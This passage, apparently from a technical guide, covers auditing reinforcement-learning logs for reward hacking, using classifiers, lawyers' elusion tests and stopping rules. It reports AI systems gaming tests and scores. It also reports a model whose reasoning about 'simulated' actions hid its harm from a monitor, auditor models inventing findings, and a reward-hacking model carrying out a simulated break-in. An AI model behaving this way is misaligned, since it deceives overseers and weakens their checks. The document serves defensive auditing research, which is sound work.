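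A model's reasoning can also mislead the reviewer. One of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, however, the monitor probably would have detected nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. A second-stage review should therefore run both with and without the reasoning, and escalate anything that either run flags.

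AI agents that search a log may also report hacks that aren't there. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to look for hidden behaviors in other models. With simple rewards, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Rosu and Wang had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms low. A developer can likewise test a search agent by giving it some batches of episodes that reviewers know to be honest.

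### Starting from known hacks

Once reviewers have confirmed some hacks, they can use them to find similar ones:

1. Train a classifier on the confirmed hacks and on honest episodes.
2. Rank the unread episodes by how closely they resemble the hacks.
3. Read the top of the list and record which episodes are hacks.
4. Retrain the classifier with the new labels and repeat.

Lawyers and medical researchers use this procedure to search large document collections. Bron and colleagues report that the best systems find all the relevant scientific abstracts after people have read 5% to 40% of a collection. A fixed rule may be enough for exploits with a recognizable signature. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which describes a model for command-line work, combines such rules with a language model that checks commands, tool outputs and submitted solutions for leaked fixes, access to hidden tests and altered scoring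 scripts.

This procedure leads reviewers to episodes like those they have already found, so it works best for finding episodes that were missed at random. To find new exploits, reviewers can start with high-scoring episodes from late in a run, where exploits that have spread should be most common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a scoring model, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Hacking emerged in six of eight training runs, starting at an estimated step between 68 and 478. In five of the six, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Reviewers should also read some early episodes, because bad behavior can also become rarer during training, as Mythos 5's reckless actions in simulated tasks did.

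The search can also begin with the finished model's behavior. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic looked for the same kind of biased reasoning in its training data. A classifier flagged mild forms in roughly 2% to 4% of the episodes from five models. In 42% of the flagged episodes, the model had reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. The search led Anthropic to flawed tasks but not to a single root cause. The rate of biased reasoning didn't rise during training. Finding similar behavior in the log doesn't prove that the model learned from it. To establish that, the developer would have to train again without those episodes and compare the results.

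### Elusion tests and stopping rules

Courts can require lawyers to hand over relevant documents from collections too large to read, so lawyers have to decide when they have searched enough. To check a search, they draw a random sample from the documents it rejected and estimate elusion, the share of rejected documents that are relevant. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes a US case, *City of Rockford*, in which the court required this test even though the parties had agreed on a simple keyword search.

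In the million-episode audit, elusion is the 0.2% of unflagged episodes that are hacks. A low value can be misleading when hacks are rare. A developer who has found 18,000 hacks and then reads 1,500 clean unflagged episodes can infer a recall of at least

18,000 / (18,000 + 0.002 × 972,200) ≈ 90%

If only 0.2% of the million episodes were hacks, the same monitor would find 1,800 of them, and the same clean sample would guarantee only that recall is at least about 48%.

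Lawyers commonly search until few new documents turn up, test a sample of the rest, and stop if it contains nothing relevant. Otherwise, they search further and test again. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain why this "accept on zero" rule is invalid when repeated. Each test is another chance to get a sample with nothing relevant by luck. Suppose 2,000 hacks remain and further searching finds none of them because the search systematically misses them. One sample of 1,500 has about a 5% chance of containing no hacks, but with five such samples, the chance that at least one contains none is 21%.

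A developer who tests repeatedly can keep the total risk of error to at most 5% by making each test stricter than the last. The first test can allow a 2.5% risk, the second 1.25%, the third 0.625%, and so on. Ruling out a rate p at risk α takes −ln(α)/p clean reviews. For a rate of 0.2%, that is about 1,840 reviews in the first round, 2,190 in the second and 2,540 in the third.

Lewis and colleagues also analyze Cormack and Grossman's Target rule, which remains valid however often the developer checks it. Reviewers first sample documents at random until they find ten relevant ones, which they keep hidden from the people or programs conducting the search. The search may stop only when it has found all ten on its own.

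Suppose the search has found a share t of all hacks. The chance that it has found every one of k randomly chosen hacks is tᵏ. For ten hacks and t = 0.74, this is about 5%, so if the search has found all ten, we can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 74%. Showing a recall of at least 80% with the same confidence takes 14 randomly chosen hacks, and 90% takes 29, provided the search has found all of them. If 2% of the log's episodes are hacks, reviewers would have to read about 700 random episodes to collect 14 hacks, or about 7,000 if only 0.2% are.

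Using the smallest possible target set can make the search needlessly long, because the search must continue until it finds even the hardest hack in the set. With a target set of 30 hacks, the developer can stop after finding 28 and still be 95% confident of 80% recall. For one of the nine document categories that Lewis and colleagues tested, the worst of 100 trials took 14 times as much work with a target set of 14 as with one of 30.

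These guarantees cover recall over all hacks together. If one exploit accounts for a tenth of the hacks, a random sample of 14 hacks will miss it 23% of the time, so the search could pass without finding that exploit.

Stopping rules that require less reading provide less protection. One common rule is to stop after 50 or 200 irrelevant documents in a row, which Bron and colleagues say often results in low recall or saves little work. With 2,000 hacks left in the million-episode audit, 200 random unflagged episodes would all be clean about 66% of the time. Bron and colleagues also describe a much more cautious rule that ends with random sampling and a statistical test. It missed its 95% recall target in only 0.59% of runs, but saved an average of just 17% of the reading.

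### When to stop

Legal stopping rules apply only to the documents. A developer also has a repaired model to test, which may still use an exploit that reviewers never recognized in the log. A stopping rule for reward hacking should cover both:

1. Before the search, the developer sets the highest acceptable rates, for example 0.2% of unflagged episodes and 1% of test tasks. They also set aside a group of exploitable tasks, which nobody may use for training, for building the monitor or for choosing a repair.
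2. Reviewers search the log, and the developer repairs the environments and the model based on what they find.
3. Reviewers read a new random sample of the remaining unflagged episodes, mixed with known hacks to measure their recall. The sample covers every environment and includes episodes that the first-stage scan set aside.
4. The repaired model attempts some of the reserved tasks, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts that invite hacking.
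5. The developer stops if the log and the model both pass in the same round. Otherwise, they add the new hacks to the next search and use fresh episodes, fresh tasks and a stricter test.

The reserved tasks need exploits that a program can detect with certainty, or the test will miss the same hacks that the monitor misses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds such tasks by planting vulnerabilities in a terminal environment and automatically recording when an agent exploits one. The planted exploits should include types that the audit never found, since the repair may have removed only the types it did find.

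With ordinary prompts, 300 attempts without a hack rule out a hack rate above 1%, if each attempt is on a different task. This test can miss a habit that a slightly different prompt would bring out. In the 32B experiment by Ward and colleagues, most repair methods looked equally good until the prompt asked for hacks.

Even a model that never learned the exploit may hack when prompts invite it, so a hacking rate of zero isn't a sensible target. The developer should instead compare the repaired model with a checkpoint from before the exploit. If the checkpoint hacks on 30% of tasks, testing each model on about 360 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Some of the prompts should resemble any inoculation instruction used in training, since those are the most likely to bring the behavior back.

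A few tests should also go beyond the exploit. Anthropic simulated an attack in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs.

If the log passes but the model fails, the reviewers have probably overlooked an exploit, or the repair hasn't undone what the model already learned. If the model passes but the log fails, the remaining hacks may not have affected the model yet, but they could if the developer trains on the log again.

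Reviewers may not recognize every kind of hack, however many episodes they find clean. If they don't count tampering with tests as a hack when the solution is also correct, they could read all million episodes and report a rate of zero. The number of hacks in a log also doesn't determine what a model learned from it. Anthropic lists several sources of misalignment that leave no detectable sign in this stage of training, including unbalanced data in which each example looks harmless on its own. GPT-4o-mini began to hack more after training on 146 honest answers, which a correct count of zero hacks would not have predicted.
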